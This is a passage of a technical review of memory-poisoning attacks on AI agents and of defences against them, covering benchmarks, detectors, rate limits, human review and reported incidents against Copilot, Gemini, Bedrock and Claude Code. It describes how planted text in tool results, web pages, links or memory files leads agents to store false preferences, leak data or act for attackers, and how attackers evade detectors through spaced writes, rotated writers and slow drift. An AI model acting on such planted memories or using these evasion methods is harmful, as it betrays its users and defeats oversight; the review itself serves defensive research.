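PromptArmor, which uses a large language model as its guard, did best but still missed more than half of the weak-signal attacks. Training on memory attacks helped only a little. After this training, PIGuard detected more weak-signal attacks (46.7%), but its detection of strong-signal attacks fell to 48.3% and it flagged 5.3% of harmless text. An adapted version of PromptArmor detected fewer attacks than the original.

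Even a false alarm rate of 1% matters when attacks are rare. If one document in a thousand contained an attack, PromptArmor would flag about ten harmless documents per thousand and catch the attack about two times in three. Roughly 15 of every 16 alarms would then be false, and users who were sent every alarm would soon learn to ignore them.

### One poisoned observation over many sessions

MPBench covers one later session, but in *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) followed planted text through as many as 60. They built 155 multi-session runs from tasks in office work, travel, banking and Slack. In each run they added hostile text to a single tool result, normally in the first session, and the agent then carried on with ordinary tasks. They compared five memory systems, mainly using GPT-5.6-Luna. They also tested a refined attack, in which another model revised the hostile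 text using feedback from trial runs.

The table covers the 93 runs that stayed within one kind of work.

| Memory system | Runs in which the text was stored | Later tasks that retrieved it | Later tasks affected | Later tasks affected, refined attack | Runs affected, refined attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-Mem | 98.9% | 89.8% | 21.0% | 44.0% | 71.0% |
| Graphiti | 98.4% | 33.4% | 7.8% | 9.3% | 30.1% |
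| Letta | 98.9% | 64.9% | 15.3% | 46.3% | 50.5% |
| Mem0 | 60.8% | 56.7% | 7.9% | 21.0% | 39.8% |
| Memora | 97.9% | 86.2% | 20.4% | 29.8% | 66.7% |

The ordinary attack affected less than 8% of later tasks with Mem0 and Graphiti, even though Yang and colleagues tested no defences. Mem0's writer extracts facts from a session and probably loses some hostile text. The refined attack got past it more often, in 77.4% of runs. Graphiti stores the whole episode but returns only short facts about relations between things, which can omit the hostile text. Neither design checks anything, so a developer shouldn't rely on either as a gate.

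The planted text also spread. When an agent acts on a bad memory, it may record what it did, which creates a new entry with the same content. An update can also add the planted text to a harmless entry. Depending on the memory system, 18–40% of the retrievals that contained planted content included at least one entry created or changed in these ways under the ordinary attack, and 37–63% did under the refined attack. Yang and colleagues suggest that several entries with the same message can look like an established requirement. To stop this spread, a gate has to apply the least-trusted-input rule to the agent's records of its own actions too.

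A test that ended with the first session would have missed much of the harm. The refined attack changed the agent's behaviour immediately in 9.7% of Mem0 runs but affected 21.0% of later tasks.

The attack is weaker when the memory already holds many other entries, because the planted entry has to outrank them to be retrieved. In 31 of the runs, the researchers first filled the store with an average of 48 harmless conversations. Four of the five systems still stored the hostile text more than 95% of the time, but it affected at most 5.3% of later tasks, and none with Letta. However, 45% of Memora runs still contained at least one affected task.

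### MINJA and the health-record re-test

An earlier attack, MINJA (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025), had suggested that poisoning was close to certain to succeed. In MINJA, an ordinary user of an agent with shared memory asks questions that lead the agent to write misleading records, which then affect the answers other users get. Dong, Xu and colleagues reported that more than 95% of injections succeeded and that, on most datasets, more than 70% of attacks changed the answer.

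Those tests began with little in memory. In *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, Devarangadi Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026) repeated the attack on an agent that answers clinicians' questions from health records. The attacker wanted a question about one patient to return another patient's data. The researchers tried 50 versions of the attack, first with an empty memory and then with six legitimate entries, two of which concerned the patient.

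| Model | Empty memory | Six legitimate entries | Six legitimate entries, ten entries retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 62% | 6.7% | 38% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52.9% | 0% | 27.3% |

In the first two tests, the agent retrieved at most three entries. When the store held legitimate entries, most of the ones it retrieved were correct examples. When it retrieved ten, the planted entries were among them again, and the attack's success rate rose. The attacker also sent four messages instead of two in the ten-entry test, but that change alone made no significant difference.

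In the second test, Llama accepted almost every injection but still gave no wrong answers, because it followed the correct examples. The protection therefore did not come from refusing to store bad entries. Devarangadi Sunil and colleagues infer that a hospital system with millions of records would be much harder to attack. This is plausible, but their evidence is one question about one pair of patients, and their agent matched memories by spelling rather than meaning. In MemoryDojo, a much larger history reduced the attack's effect but did not eliminate it.

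### Trust scores without a workable threshold

Devarangadi Sunil and colleagues also built a defence that gives each candidate memory a trust score between 0 and 1. To set the score, a model first assesses the agent's output, including its relevance and the safety of any code. The system also checks for known signs of poisoning and compares the answer with the dataset. It stores only candidates that score high enough, and it lowers the scores of old entries over time.

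With GPT-4o-mini, the defence rejected all 23 candidates that reached it, including harmless ones, so nothing entered the memory, including attacks. None of the candidates scored above 0.4.

With Gemini-2.0-Flash, it accepted 82 of 151 candidates, 54 of them attacks and 28 ordinary queries, and gave all 82 a score of 1.0. The workload was mostly attacks, so these proportions don't carry over to normal use, but the pattern of scores is a more general problem. Every rejected candidate scored 0.4 or less, so any threshold between 0.4 and 1.0 would have produced the same decisions. A retrieval filter with a threshold of 0.5 would also have let all 54 attacks through.

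The researchers recommend calibrating the threshold more carefully. That might help with GPT-4o-mini, if its harmless candidates scored higher than the attacks. It can't help with Gemini, because attacks and ordinary entries had the same score. Their better suggestion is to use a database the agent can't change to check a claim that a patient's records have moved. For a preference, the nearest equivalent to that database is what the user wrote, or the user's answer to a direct question.

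### Harmless alone, harmful together

The strongest objection to relying on a write gate is that some harm doesn't exist yet when the gate makes its decision. Gao, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *MemPoison*, distinguish three kinds of attack:

- **Direct:** one entry is harmful as it stands.
- **Compositional:** several entries are plausible separately but mislead the agent when it retrieves them together. For example, separate entries might establish that an alternative service exists, that it is better than the usual one, and how to reach it.
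- **Dormant:** an entry has no effect until a particular task or situation comes up.

A gate judges a candidate without knowing which entries the agent will later retrieve alongside it, or for what task. Gao and colleagues argue that it must therefore either admit plausible pieces that together form an attack, or reject harmless information and make the memory useless. In their control test, a gate that rejected every update cut corrupted responses to 3.7%, but the agent then completed only 2.2% of tasks that depended on a legitimate update.

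The benchmark has 1,227 cases, 661 of which target the user's preferences. The tests covered ten models and three kinds of memory store, with twelve defences and with none. The table gives the share of later responses that matched the attacker's aim.

| Defence | Direct | Compositional | Dormant | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.4% | 51.7% | 76.7% | 62.6% |
| Consistency check before storage | 4.8% | 22.5% | 27.8% | 20.1% |
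| Language model as judge before storage | 12.1% | 22.4% | 19.2% | 17.8% |
| Filter for unusual content before storage | 41.1% | 20.4% | 54.1% | 43.4% |
| Version of the health-record sanitiser | 8.4% | 29.8% | 37.0% | 27.3% |
| Lower weight for less trusted sources at retrieval | 43.7% | 17.0% | 71.8% | 52.4% |
| Consistency check, content filter and source weights | 3.9% | 11.6% | 14.2% | 10.7% |

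To confirm the cause, the researchers removed the planted entries from the text the model read and reran each request. Between 89% and 96% of the corrupted responses became correct.

The results support the objection, but less strongly than Gao and colleagues suggest. The consistency check prevented about 89% of the corruption from direct attacks, 56% from compositional attacks and 64% from dormant attacks. The language model judge did about as well against dormant attacks as against direct ones. Gates that check one entry at a time are therefore weaker against delayed harm, but they still prevent much of it.

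The objection also applies mainly to gates that judge content. If a web page supplies a dormant instruction on where to send a monthly report, a gate could reject it on arrival because a web page has no authority to instruct the agent. In 746 of the 1,227 cases, the attack came through a tool or another agent. A policy that let only the user set preferences and instructions would catch many of these before they were stored. It would not help with the 481 cases that came through the user's own messages, or with compositional attacks made of facts the source is allowed to supply.

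Weighting entries by source helped against compositional attacks. The system multiplies each entry's relevance score by a trust weight of 0.7 for the user's messages, 0.4 for tool outputs and 0.3 for messages from other agents, and the agent reads only the three highest-scoring entries. A compositional attack fails if any of its fragments drops out of the top three. The weights barely affected direct and dormant attacks because these need only one entry to stay in.

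The combined defence cut corruption to 10.7%, and accuracy on clean tasks was 93.8%, compared with 94.4% without a defence. The consistency and content filters let the original background information into memory without checking it, and the clean tasks involved no later updates. The accuracy figure therefore doesn't measure how many genuine new preferences the filters would refuse.

The consistency check's formula suggests that it would refuse some. It compares a candidate *x* with a trusted memory *m* and computes a risk:

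*r*(*x*, *m*) = min(1, 0.45*a* + 0.35*s* + 0.20*u*)

Here *a* measures shared words, *s* marks a conflict in details such as web or email addresses, and *u* marks words that announce a change. The gate rejects the candidate if the risk *r* exceeds 0.58. Suppose the store records that the user prefers early flights for work, and the user asks to switch to late ones. If *a* is 0.9 and *u* is 1, *r* is 0.605 and the gate rejects a true update, because it can't distinguish a user's change of mind from an attacker's false update.

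The corruption rate also depends on how the agent searches its memory. With 500 background records in Mem0, about 21% of responses were corrupted when the agent searched by meaning alone, and roughly twice as many when it also matched keywords.

### Checks at retrieval and before action

The usual reply to the objection is to add checks where the harm appears. When the agent retrieves a memory, a check can compare it with the current request and the other relevant entries. Before the agent acts, a check can also examine the result of combining them. *A-MemGuard* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) presents a defence with checks at both points.

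For each request, the agent retrieves several related memories, four in most of the tests. The model reasons from each memory separately about how to handle the request, and the system reduces each line of reasoning *ρᵢ* to a chain of entities and relations. It then measures how far each chain departs from the whole set *P* and keeps only the memories whose chains stay within a threshold *τ*:

*M*(kept) = {*mᵢ* : *S*(*ρᵢ*, *P*) ≤ *τ*}

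*S* is the measure of divergence. The system saves rejected chains as "lessons" in a separate store. Before the agent acts, the system compares the agent's plan with these lessons and makes the agent reconsider if one is similar.

The abstract of *A-MemGuard* (ICML 2026) reports that the defence cuts attack success by more than 95%. In the tests on a health-record agent, that figure fits the retrieval stage better than the final outcome. Each cell in the table gives the rate without the defence, then with it. DPR and REALM are two methods of retrieving memories.

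| Model and retrieval method | Attack success at retrieval | Attack success in the final result | Accuracy on ordinary tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, DPR | 100% → 2.1% | 100% → 36.2% | 83.0% → 71.3% |
| Llama, DPR | 100% → 2.1% | 100% → 36.2% | 62.5% → 63.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini, REALM | 100% → 2.1% | 100% → 12.8% | 76.6% → 75.1% |
| Llama, REALM | 100% → 0% | 100% → 6.4% | 48.9% → 39.2% |

The defence clearly helps, but in half of these set-ups more than a third of attacks still succeeded, and accuracy fell by about ten points or more in two of them. On a question-answering task, the final attack success rate fell by only 5 to 19 points. For an attack in the style of MINJA, the rate fell from about 67% to 26% with GPT-4o-mini and from 66% to 23% with Llama. Each request also takes more computation, because every retrieved memory needs its own line of reasoning.

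Comparison works better when the agent retrieves more memories. In one set-up, final attack success was 42.1% with two retrieved memories and 4.3% with eight. Wei and colleagues assume that most of the relevant memories are honest. A new user's store may hold only one or two entries on a subject, and planted text could outnumber the honest entries if it spreads as it did in MemoryDojo. Comparison could also treat an honest exception as an outlier, such as one recent entry recording that someone no longer likes early flights when five older entries record that they do.

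A-MemGuard also defends only partly against compositional attacks. The model reasons from one memory at a time, so each fragment may lead to harmless reasoning, and the fragments combine only in the final plan. The lesson store would catch that plan only if the system had already recorded a similar mistake.

A check on the action itself doesn't depend on recognising the fragments. Suppose an attack ends with the agent sending a file to an address. A rule like PerMIT's, which requires the user to have typed or approved that address for that tool, stops the attack however many memories led to it. Like the other designs that protect only risky actions, such a rule would still let a false preference shape a flight search.

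### Abuse that Microsoft observed

Companies have tried to plant preferences in real users' assistants. Microsoft (2026) examined links to AI assistants in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 distinct prompts from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, including finance and health. The links were often behind a button for summarising a page. Clicking it opened the user's assistant with a prompt already filled in, with instructions to summarise the page and to remember the company as a source to trust or recommend. All 31 were real businesses promoting themselves, and some used a free software package made for this purpose.

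Microsoft counted attempts and does not report how many people clicked, how many assistants stored the entry or whether any recommendation changed. It notes that the effect varied between assistants and over time. It showed with a fictional website that such a link could create a stored memory. The count covers only links in the email traffic Microsoft reviewed, so it cannot be used to estimate a rate for assistants in general.

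The case exposes a gap in rules about origin. The request arrives in the user's own input box, after the user's own click, so a gate that accepts only the user's words would accept it. There was no check that the user had written or approved the part about memory. A confirmation prompt showing the proposed entry would have provided that check, but it would also have interrupted the user once more.

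Microsoft says that Copilot now filters known injection patterns, separates the user's instructions from external content, monitors for new attacks and lets users view and delete saved memories. Microsoft could no longer reproduce several previously reported behaviours, but it doesn't attribute this to a particular measure. Separating external content would help against a hostile web page, but it would help against a request pre-filled by a link only if the assistant treated the link as an outside source.

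### Demonstrations against Gemini, Bedrock and Claude Code

Researchers staged the attacks on Google's Gemini and Amazon Bedrock that Dash and colleagues list among real-world incidents. In early 2025, the security researcher Johann Rehberger showed that a hostile document could make Gemini save false information about a user. Gemini saved it only after the user gave an ordinary reply, which it took as permission. It didn't check whether the reply was about saving a memory. The same weakness would let "fine" approve a general preference for early flights. Google rated the risk as low, and Gemini already notified users of each saved memory, which gave them a chance to delete it.

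Later that year, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, attacked a travel assistant built on Amazon Bedrock. A hostile web page influenced the summary the agent wrote at the end of a session, and the summary carried the attacker's instructions into later sessions. No check separated the page from the user's conversation before the agent summarised them. Amazon recommended protections that Bedrock already offered, including a filter for prompt attacks.

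The MemoryTrap demonstration bypassed the agent's memory writer. Researchers at Cisco found that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, loaded the first 200 lines of its memory files into the system prompt, where the model treated them as trusted instructions from the user. A malicious software package can change those files by running code while a developer installs it. In Help Net Security's *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users*, Idan Habler of Cisco warns that a single poisoned entry could spread to other sessions, users and subagents, the helper agents that take on parts of a task. He recommends records of origin, expiry dates and rapid quarantine.

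Claude Code did not check who had written the files before giving their contents such authority. According to OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface*, a first-hand account from Cisco's side, version 2.1.50 of Claude Code removed user memories from the system prompt. This reduces the influence of a poisoned entry, but it doesn't stop another program from editing the file. Signed writes could reveal such an edit, unless the malicious program can also reach the signing key.

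## Tests of repetition, waiting and rate limits

When the evidence for a candidate is weak, a gate can hold it as a provisional memory and wait for the preference to show up again. This suits inferred preferences because a real habit usually recurs, and waiting doesn't interrupt the user. However, it works only if the guess didn't cause the later evidence. A developer can also set a rate limit, which caps how much of the memory may change in a given period.

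### Five sightings, one observation

Suppose the agent stored "the user prefers early flights" after the wedding booking and has used it ever since. Five sessions now seem to support the preference.

| Session | What happened | Was the agent already using the guess? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The user took a dawn flight to reach a noon wedding | No |
| 2 | The agent listed early flights first, and the user took the top one | Yes |
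| 3 | The agent asked "Early flight, as usual?" and the user answered "fine" | Yes |
| 4 | The agent searched only for departures before 8:00, and the user picked one | Yes |
| 5 | The agent summarised the past trips as "usually flies early" | Yes |

A raw count of the observations gives five. The agent finds the independent support by grouping observations that share a source, a prompt or an earlier memory, and counting the groups. The guess came from session 1, and sessions 2 to 5 followed the agent's retrieval of it, so all five observations belong to one group and the independent support is one.

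*More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) distinguishes propagation, where a stored error affects the agent's behaviour, from reproduction, where the agent writes the error's influence into a new summary. In this table, propagation happens in session 2 and reproduction in session 5. Reproduction is worse for a gate that counts repetitions, because it creates another entry that looks like evidence.

*When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* describes a memory system that holds a probability for each possible value of an attribute and updates it by Bayes' rule after each observation. Counting repeats of one observation as new evidence can make such a system far too confident. If there are two possible values and the assumed error rate is 1%, each matching observation multiplies the odds by 0.99/0.01 = 99. A probability of 1% rises to 50% after one observation, 99% after two, and almost 100% after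 five. If the last four only repeat the first, the probability should have stayed at 50%.

The paper therefore weights observations by the reliability of their source. On a constructed test with contradictory and outdated evidence, this method scored 100, compared with 67 for keeping the latest value. The Bayesian update did not improve results on ordinary conversations from LoCoMo, because people rarely contradicted themselves there. The weights also have to be based on where each observation came from. When the system judged reliability by wording, a confidently phrased false entry scored 0.96. Attacks that repeated false entries many times never succeeded when trust was capped by source, but always succeeded against simpler systems.

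What counts as one source depends on the claim. Zep, a company that sells memory storage for agents, gives this rule for facts in its guidance *Defending Agent Memory Against Poisoning*: "Ten messages from one account remain one source." Applied literally, the rule would mean that a preference could never have more than one source, since only the user can show what the user likes. For preferences, it makes more sense to count separate occasions, such as trips booked for different reasons.

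Asking the model to infer the preference again doesn't count as another occasion on which the user showed it. *KEEPER* (2026) cites earlier work in which independent samples from language models repeated the same errors.

### Keeping a guess away from its own evidence

To group observations correctly, an agent has to log which memories were in the model's input each time it observed something, and keep that log intact when it summarises. In Louck's tests with eight models, a defence that tracked what each entry was derived from resisted faked corroboration, but attacks through summaries and echoes succeeded 47% of the time.

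Keeping the provisional memory out of retrieval is simpler. If the agent never uses the guess, the guess can't influence the user's next choice, so that choice is fresh evidence.

*Belief Memory* (2026) uses the term "self-reinforcing error" for a stored guess that affects the evidence for it. The paper's remedy is to store several possible conclusions with their probabilities. For the wedding flight, one entry could hold both "prefers early flights" and "takes early flights when an event requires it". This keeps the alternative available, but the agent still needs evidence from trips where the two would lead to different choices.

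The agent can still learn from choices that go against a guess it is using. If the agent lists early flights first and the user scrolls past them to book one at 15:00, that choice is good evidence against a preference for early flights, even though the guess shaped the list. A gate can therefore count contradictions while the guess is in use, but counting confirmations is riskier.

The isolation has to start with the first write. *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (2026) studies a store that the agent itself writes to, with no attacker. At each step the agent retrieves some records, answers a question and appends a new record. Each run ended at one of two extremes, and the first few steps determined which. These records are answers, not preferences, but early guesses about a user could shape later ones in the same way.

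Some memory systems would also discard repeated mentions. *SAGE* (2026), a gate that checks whether a candidate is new, performs no operation on clearly redundant facts. This saves work, with 2,297 model calls for writing compared with 3,217 for Mem0. But if a user mentions liking early flights on three separate trips, such a gate may keep no record of the last two mentions. A gate that requires repetition has to log each new occasion even when it discards the duplicate text.

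Waiting can take a long time. Someone who books a trip every three months reaches a third occasion six months after the first, and until then gets no benefit from a preference that may be correct. A provisional memory also needs an expiry rule, or the store fills up with old guesses. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* lets an unused belief fade towards complete uncertainty:

*p*ₜ(*v*) = *λ*ᵗ *p*₀(*v*) + (1 − *λ*ᵗ) / *n*

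Here *p*₀(*v*) is the original probability of the value *v*, *n* is the number of possible values, *t* is the time since the last update and *λ* sets how slowly the belief fades. With two values and *λ* = 0.99 per day, a belief of 90% drops to about 66% in 90 days. That may be right for a belief that the user has a cough, but it is too fast for the travel preferences of someone who flies four times a year. The system allows a different *λ* for each attribute, so a developer could let travel preferences fade more slowly.

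### SAGE-Mem: evidence first, belief later

In *Before It Persists*, Pandey (2026) built and tested SAGE-Mem, a system that makes this separation and is unrelated to the SAGE gate. Its first gate controls which observations may enter the store as evidence. The second promotes evidence to belief only when it is sufficiently supported, independent and free of conflict. The third uses provenance to control which retrieved memories may support the agent's reasoning. The wedding booking could stay in the evidence store indefinitely, and the four echoes should fail the independence test.

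The tests used two adversarial benchmarks. LoCoMo-Adv inserts unsupported content into long conversations with text and images. MM-BrowseComp-Adv attacks a browsing agent through web pages, text in images and image captions. The baseline, MMA, applies its defenses only at retrieval.

| Test and system | Ordinary tasks completed under attack | Attack success at writing | Attack success at retrieval |
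|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations, MMA | 65.5% | 100% | 15.8% |
| Conversations, RSum | 41.0% | 0.4% | 0.8% |
| Conversations, SAGE-Mem | 41.8% | 0.4% | at most 0.2% |
| Browsing, MMA | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Browsing, SAGE-Mem | 19.8% | 25.5% | 56.4% |
| Browsing, BrowseGuard-Extended | 9.5% | 3.7% | 36.9% |

The "at most" figure means Pandey observed no successes. By a standard statistical rule, zero successes in *n* trials gives a 95% upper bound of about 3/*n* on the success rate, so 0.2% corresponds to roughly 1,500 trials.

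SAGE-Mem kept almost all the planted content out of the conversation store, but the agent completed over a third fewer ordinary tasks than the baseline. At the more conservative setting given in the abstract of *Before It Persists*, no attack succeeded and completion fell from 64.2% to 46.0%. That is a large loss for a personal assistant, though preventing an attack on a bank's agent might justify it.

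The browsing results are more mixed. BrowseGuard, a version with write rules specific to browsing, blocked all 388 attempts to overwrite a correct answer. Its completion rate was low but hardly changed under attack (15.5%, against 16.0% without one). A variant that relied only on prior trust in each source admitted 33.3% of the overwrites, and 83.0% of attacks succeeded at retrieval. Against the wider set of five attacks, BrowseGuard-Extended let few entries in, but more than a third of attacks still succeeded at retrieval, possibly because the agent retrieved a few bad entries repeatedly.

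The promotion rule's contribution is hard to isolate because the retrieval figures reflect all three gates together, and RSum, another method in the comparison, did almost as well on conversations. The benchmarks measure planted content, so they don't show how many true preferences would remain stuck as evidence or for how long. The rule against conflicts could also block a genuine change of mind.

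### What a rate limit bounds

A rate limit can cap the number of changes, their size, or how quickly they follow one another, for each source and period. If each of *s* sources may make *r* changes a day, then after *t* days:

number of changes ≤ *r* × *s* × *t*

A rate limit bounds the damage only if something else bounds the harm that one change can do. As Dash and colleagues stress, a single write can influence an agent for a long time, and an attacker who needs only one entry stays within any limit above zero.

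If an agent accepts at most two changes a day from each source, a new user who states 15 preferences on the first day waits eight days until they are all stored. An attacker who controls five sources, such as five websites that the agent reads, could make ten changes a day, or 80 over the same eight days. The limit slows the honest user more than the attacker because the user is only one source.

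A single limit for the whole store would stop the attacker from gaining by adding sources. But the attacker's entries could then use up the daily allowance and keep out the user's preferences, so the gate would have to reserve part of the allowance for the user.

Zep recommends rate limits per source and time window against flooding and fake corroboration, but reports no test of them. *The Price of Safety* (2026), a study of the drawbacks of memory defences, sorts defences applied when a memory is written into content scanning, provenance tags and anomaly scores, and does not list rate limits. *MemForm* (2026) tested five defences against attacks on how memories form, and none of the five limits the rate of writes. More than 60% of attacks on the evidence, scope and selection of memories succeeded even against the best of these defences. Rate limits may help where those defences fail, but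 this is untested.

Slowing writes to a store may not make it safer in the long run. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) found that agents with memory broke safety rules more often the longer they had been accumulating it. Changing the order of the interactions showed that the accumulated content, not its order, caused the increase. If that holds generally, a rate limit would postpone the problem, and capping the store's total size or pruning it regularly might help more.

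### Exemptions, topics and delays

Exempting what the user states explicitly would remove the eight-day wait. All 15 preferences would be stored on the first day, and the limit would apply only to inferences and outside material. The exemption's reliability depends on how well the gate identifies the user's own statements. If the gate checked only which input box the text came from, it would also exempt text from the pre-filled links that Microsoft found. The exemption should cover only text that the user typed or entries that the user confirmed.

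If a policy lets only the user set personal preferences, the five websites cannot change them, with or without a rate limit. The limit then mainly restricts the agent's own inferences, which is still useful because an agent that draws ten conclusions from one evening of holiday planning is probably overinterpreting.

A cap by topic limits how quickly the agent's beliefs about one part of the user's life can change. Suppose the 15 preferences fall evenly into five topics and the gate allows one change per topic per day. The user waits three days instead of eight, and an attacker can change flight preferences only once a day, however many sources they control. But an attacker who targets all five topics still gets five changes a day, and someone has to decide how to divide preferences into topics. The cap also delays genuine changes that cluster by topic, as when someone plans a whole holiday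 at once.

Delays make most sense where a wrong entry could do serious damage. TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* (2026) covers a proposal by the security company Forcepoint to hold conflicting memories until the user confirms them, and to give more weight to fields for payments, banking and security. If the agent notifies the user, a two-day delay leaves time to cancel a change to a bank account, but without a notice it only postpones the wrong entry. For payments, Zep advises that the agent look up the account in an authoritative system at the moment of payment and never copy it from memory, which is stricter and seems better.

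A list of sensitive fields would miss traits such as "the user is impatient", but *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* found that these can cause tool-call drift in seven leading models. *DriftGuard* (2026) describes a more direct test, in which a model assesses whether removing a memory would change the outcome of the current task, rather than whether the memory looks suspicious. A write gate can't apply this test because the tasks that would use the memory come later.

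### Bursts of related entries

Attackers who plant many entries quickly leave a pattern in the records of who wrote what and when. Deshmukh, Das and Kiran (2026), in *MemShield*, use this pattern to detect coordinated poisoning. Their defence acts at retrieval, not at writing, so the entries it flags are already in the store. For each batch of *k* retrieved entries, it computes three measures without reading the content:

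- **Burst in time:** the share of pairs of entries written within a set interval of each other.
- **Writer overlap:** 1 minus the number of different writers divided by the number of entries.
- **Context overlap:** the largest share of entries with the same context label, such as one session.

In the paper's example, a user asks whether a vegan could eat a Reuben sandwich, and the agent retrieves four entries. One writer planted three of them within four seconds in a single session, and the fourth is a genuine definition. Three of the six possible pairs are close in time, so the burst measure is 0.50. The four entries have two writers, so the overlap is 0.50, and three of the four share a session, so the third measure is 0.75. A weighted combination of these comes to 0.91, which is above the threshold of 0.78, so the system flags the batch. When a batch scores below the threshold, a language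 model judges each entry separately.

Across 48 combinations of models, retrieval methods and datasets, the three measures caught 99% of poisoned batches without calling a language model, while the model judge alone caught 38%. The full system wrongly flagged 9.6% of clean batches. Deshmukh and Das describe the results in their abstract as within a statistical bound of about 8.2%, but that bound covers only the judge's false alarms, not those added by the other measures.

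Detection fell to 87% when attackers spread out the writing times, 73% when they rotated writers and 47% when they evaded all three measures. The method is not designed to catch a single planted entry, because one entry alone shows no coordination.

The measures work better for a shared store than for a personal one. If one user states four travel preferences within minutes in one session, the burst measure is 1, the writer overlap is 0.75 and the context overlap is 1. Each is at least as high as it was for the poisoned sandwich batch, so with the same weights and threshold, the system would flag the user's own preferences. A developer could use the same measures to slow suspicious writes before storage, but would first have to account for ordinary users who set up their assistant in one evening.

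### Slow drift

A patient attacker can avoid bursts. A researcher at the University of Regina and Hadis Karimipour of the University of Calgary followed agents over many steps in 2,614 simulated attack runs. They compared chain poisoning, policy rewriting, backdoors that wait for a trigger, and slow drift. In an article that Stuff republished from The Conversation, the Regina researcher writes that slow-drift and backdoor attacks could escape evaluations that looked only at individual steps, until their effects appeared in later interactions. The study appeared in the journal IEEE Access, according to the Russian news report *ИИ-агенты научились скрывать атаку в собственной памяти* (2026), which adds that simulated attacks don't show how common real ones are.

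In these runs, some attacks looked more worrying at one stage and less worrying at the next before they succeeded, so a monitor that resets after a quiet session could miss them.

A rate limit is a poor defence against slow drift, because the changes are too infrequent to reach the limit. Suppose an entry changes once a week, from "took an early flight" to "often takes early flights", then to "prefers early flights" and finally to "show only early flights". That is three changes in four weeks, and a limit of two changes a day would allow 56.

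The gate could check each rewrite against the original conversation and also limit the total change since the user last saw the entry. It could then hold back a change from "took an early flight" to "often takes early flights" until the user has taken early flights on other occasions. Neither account of the study reports a test of such a limit.

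## Human review: what people catch and what it costs them

A system that waits for more evidence before storing an inference about whether a user likes early flights may wait for months, while the user could answer in a few seconds. Asking works well here because nobody knows the answer better than the user.

An expert judging a reusable lesson has less information to work with. Suppose a coding agent fixes a bug and proposes to remember that a passing test run confirms a fix in this project. The expert has to decide whether the evidence supports this, whether it holds beyond one bug, and whether it could mislead an agent later. The record of the task often doesn't answer these questions.

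### GovMem: store, reject or ask a person

Qi, Xu and Li (2026), in *When Not to Write Memory*, measured what such reviews cost. Their gate, GovMem, checks lessons that agents draw from records of their own work, in four steps:

1. It groups similar observations into one candidate and keeps the record of where each came from.
2. It estimates how much independent support the candidate has.
3. It looks for counterevidence and checks whether the candidate's scope fits.
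4. It promotes the candidate to long-term memory, rejects it, or sends it to a person.

The main test used 120 candidates from 79 recorded agent runs and some project reports. Human annotators labelled each candidate as safe to store automatically, unsafe, or in need of review. A candidate counted as safe only if its support was independent or explicitly verified, its scope was clear, and no strong counterexample was visible. By the published rates, 67 of the 120 met this standard.

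In the table, false promotion is the share of automatically stored memories that the annotators had not labelled safe. Direct recall is the share of safe candidates that the gate stored without sending them to a person. The counts follow from the published rates.

| Rule | Stored automatically | Of these, not labelled safe | False promotion | Sent to a person | Review burden | Direct recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
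| Check of source and scope | 105 | 39 | 0.371 | 5 | 0.042 | 0.985 |
| GPT-5.5 as judge | 72 | 7 | 0.097 | 45 | 0.375 | 0.970 |
| Review of all correlated evidence | 61 | 2 | 0.033 | 59 | 0.492 | 0.881 |
| GovMem | 31 | 1 | 0.032 | 83 | 0.692 | 0.448 |

GovMem reduced false promotion to 0.032, compared with 0.371 for the check of source and scope, mostly by leaving the decision to people. It rejected only six candidates outright and sent 83 to review, including 37 that the annotators had labelled safe.

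A much simpler rule did nearly as well. It sends every candidate whose evidence isn't independent to a person, and applies the source and scope check to the rest. It let through one more bad memory than GovMem did but needed 24 fewer reviews. GovMem seems to need more reviews because it also flags candidates with good evidence. In a subset of 83 candidates, it flagged 25 of the 46 that had independent support. Qi and colleagues concede that GovMem doesn't beat the simpler rule here, and suggest GovMem for systems that need a structured record of each decision.

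The GPT-5.5 judge required the fewest reviews of the three stricter rules. It stored 65 of the 67 safe candidates directly, along with seven bad ones. Switching from the judge to the simple rule adds 14 reviews and prevents five bad memories, or about three reviews for each. Switching from the simple rule to GovMem adds another 24 reviews and prevents one more bad memory, which is probably worthwhile for few agents.

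All 120 candidates came from the researchers' own project, so the numbers may differ elsewhere. On the 35 candidates that Qi and colleagues kept out of development, GovMem's false promotion rate was 0.111, with an interval from 0 to 0.375. They also tested GovMem on a synthetic benchmark built around the same signals it uses. There it appeared to need far less human review, with a review burden of 0.151, a false promotion rate of 0.040 and a recall of 0.960.

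### Two experts and 133 candidates

Qi and colleagues then drew 361 candidates from public runs of two coding agents, SWE-agent and OpenHands. Two reviewers judged 133 of them: 11 that had passed an automatic verification check, 72 that GovMem's rule had promoted although they had looked suspicious in a first analysis, and 50 borderline cases.

None of the 133 candidates was safe to store automatically. The final labels rejected 114, including all 11 that had passed verification, and held 19 for review. The evidence for those 11 was usually routine output from a testing tool, a file listing or the agent's own account of its debugging, which resembles verification but doesn't verify the lesson. The researchers picked the 133 candidates for being important and doubtful, so the result is little guide to lessons in general, but it is strong evidence against that verification check.

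Before they resolved their differences, the two reviewers had given the same label to 78 of the 133 candidates (58.6%). Cohen's kappa corrects such a figure for agreement by chance:

*κ* = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected if each reviewer assigned labels at random in their usual proportions. Qi and colleagues report a kappa of 0.208, which implies that *p*ₑ was about 48%. The reviewers therefore agreed only modestly more often than they would have by chance.

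Most of the disagreements were about whether to reject a suspicious candidate or hold it, and the two reviewers never both labelled a candidate safe. The low kappa matters less for a gate that only decides whether to store something without asking than it does for the held candidates, because somebody eventually has to decide about those. The reviewers also agreed on how the observations depended on each other in only 56.4% of cases (kappa 0.397), and the simple rule relies on that label.

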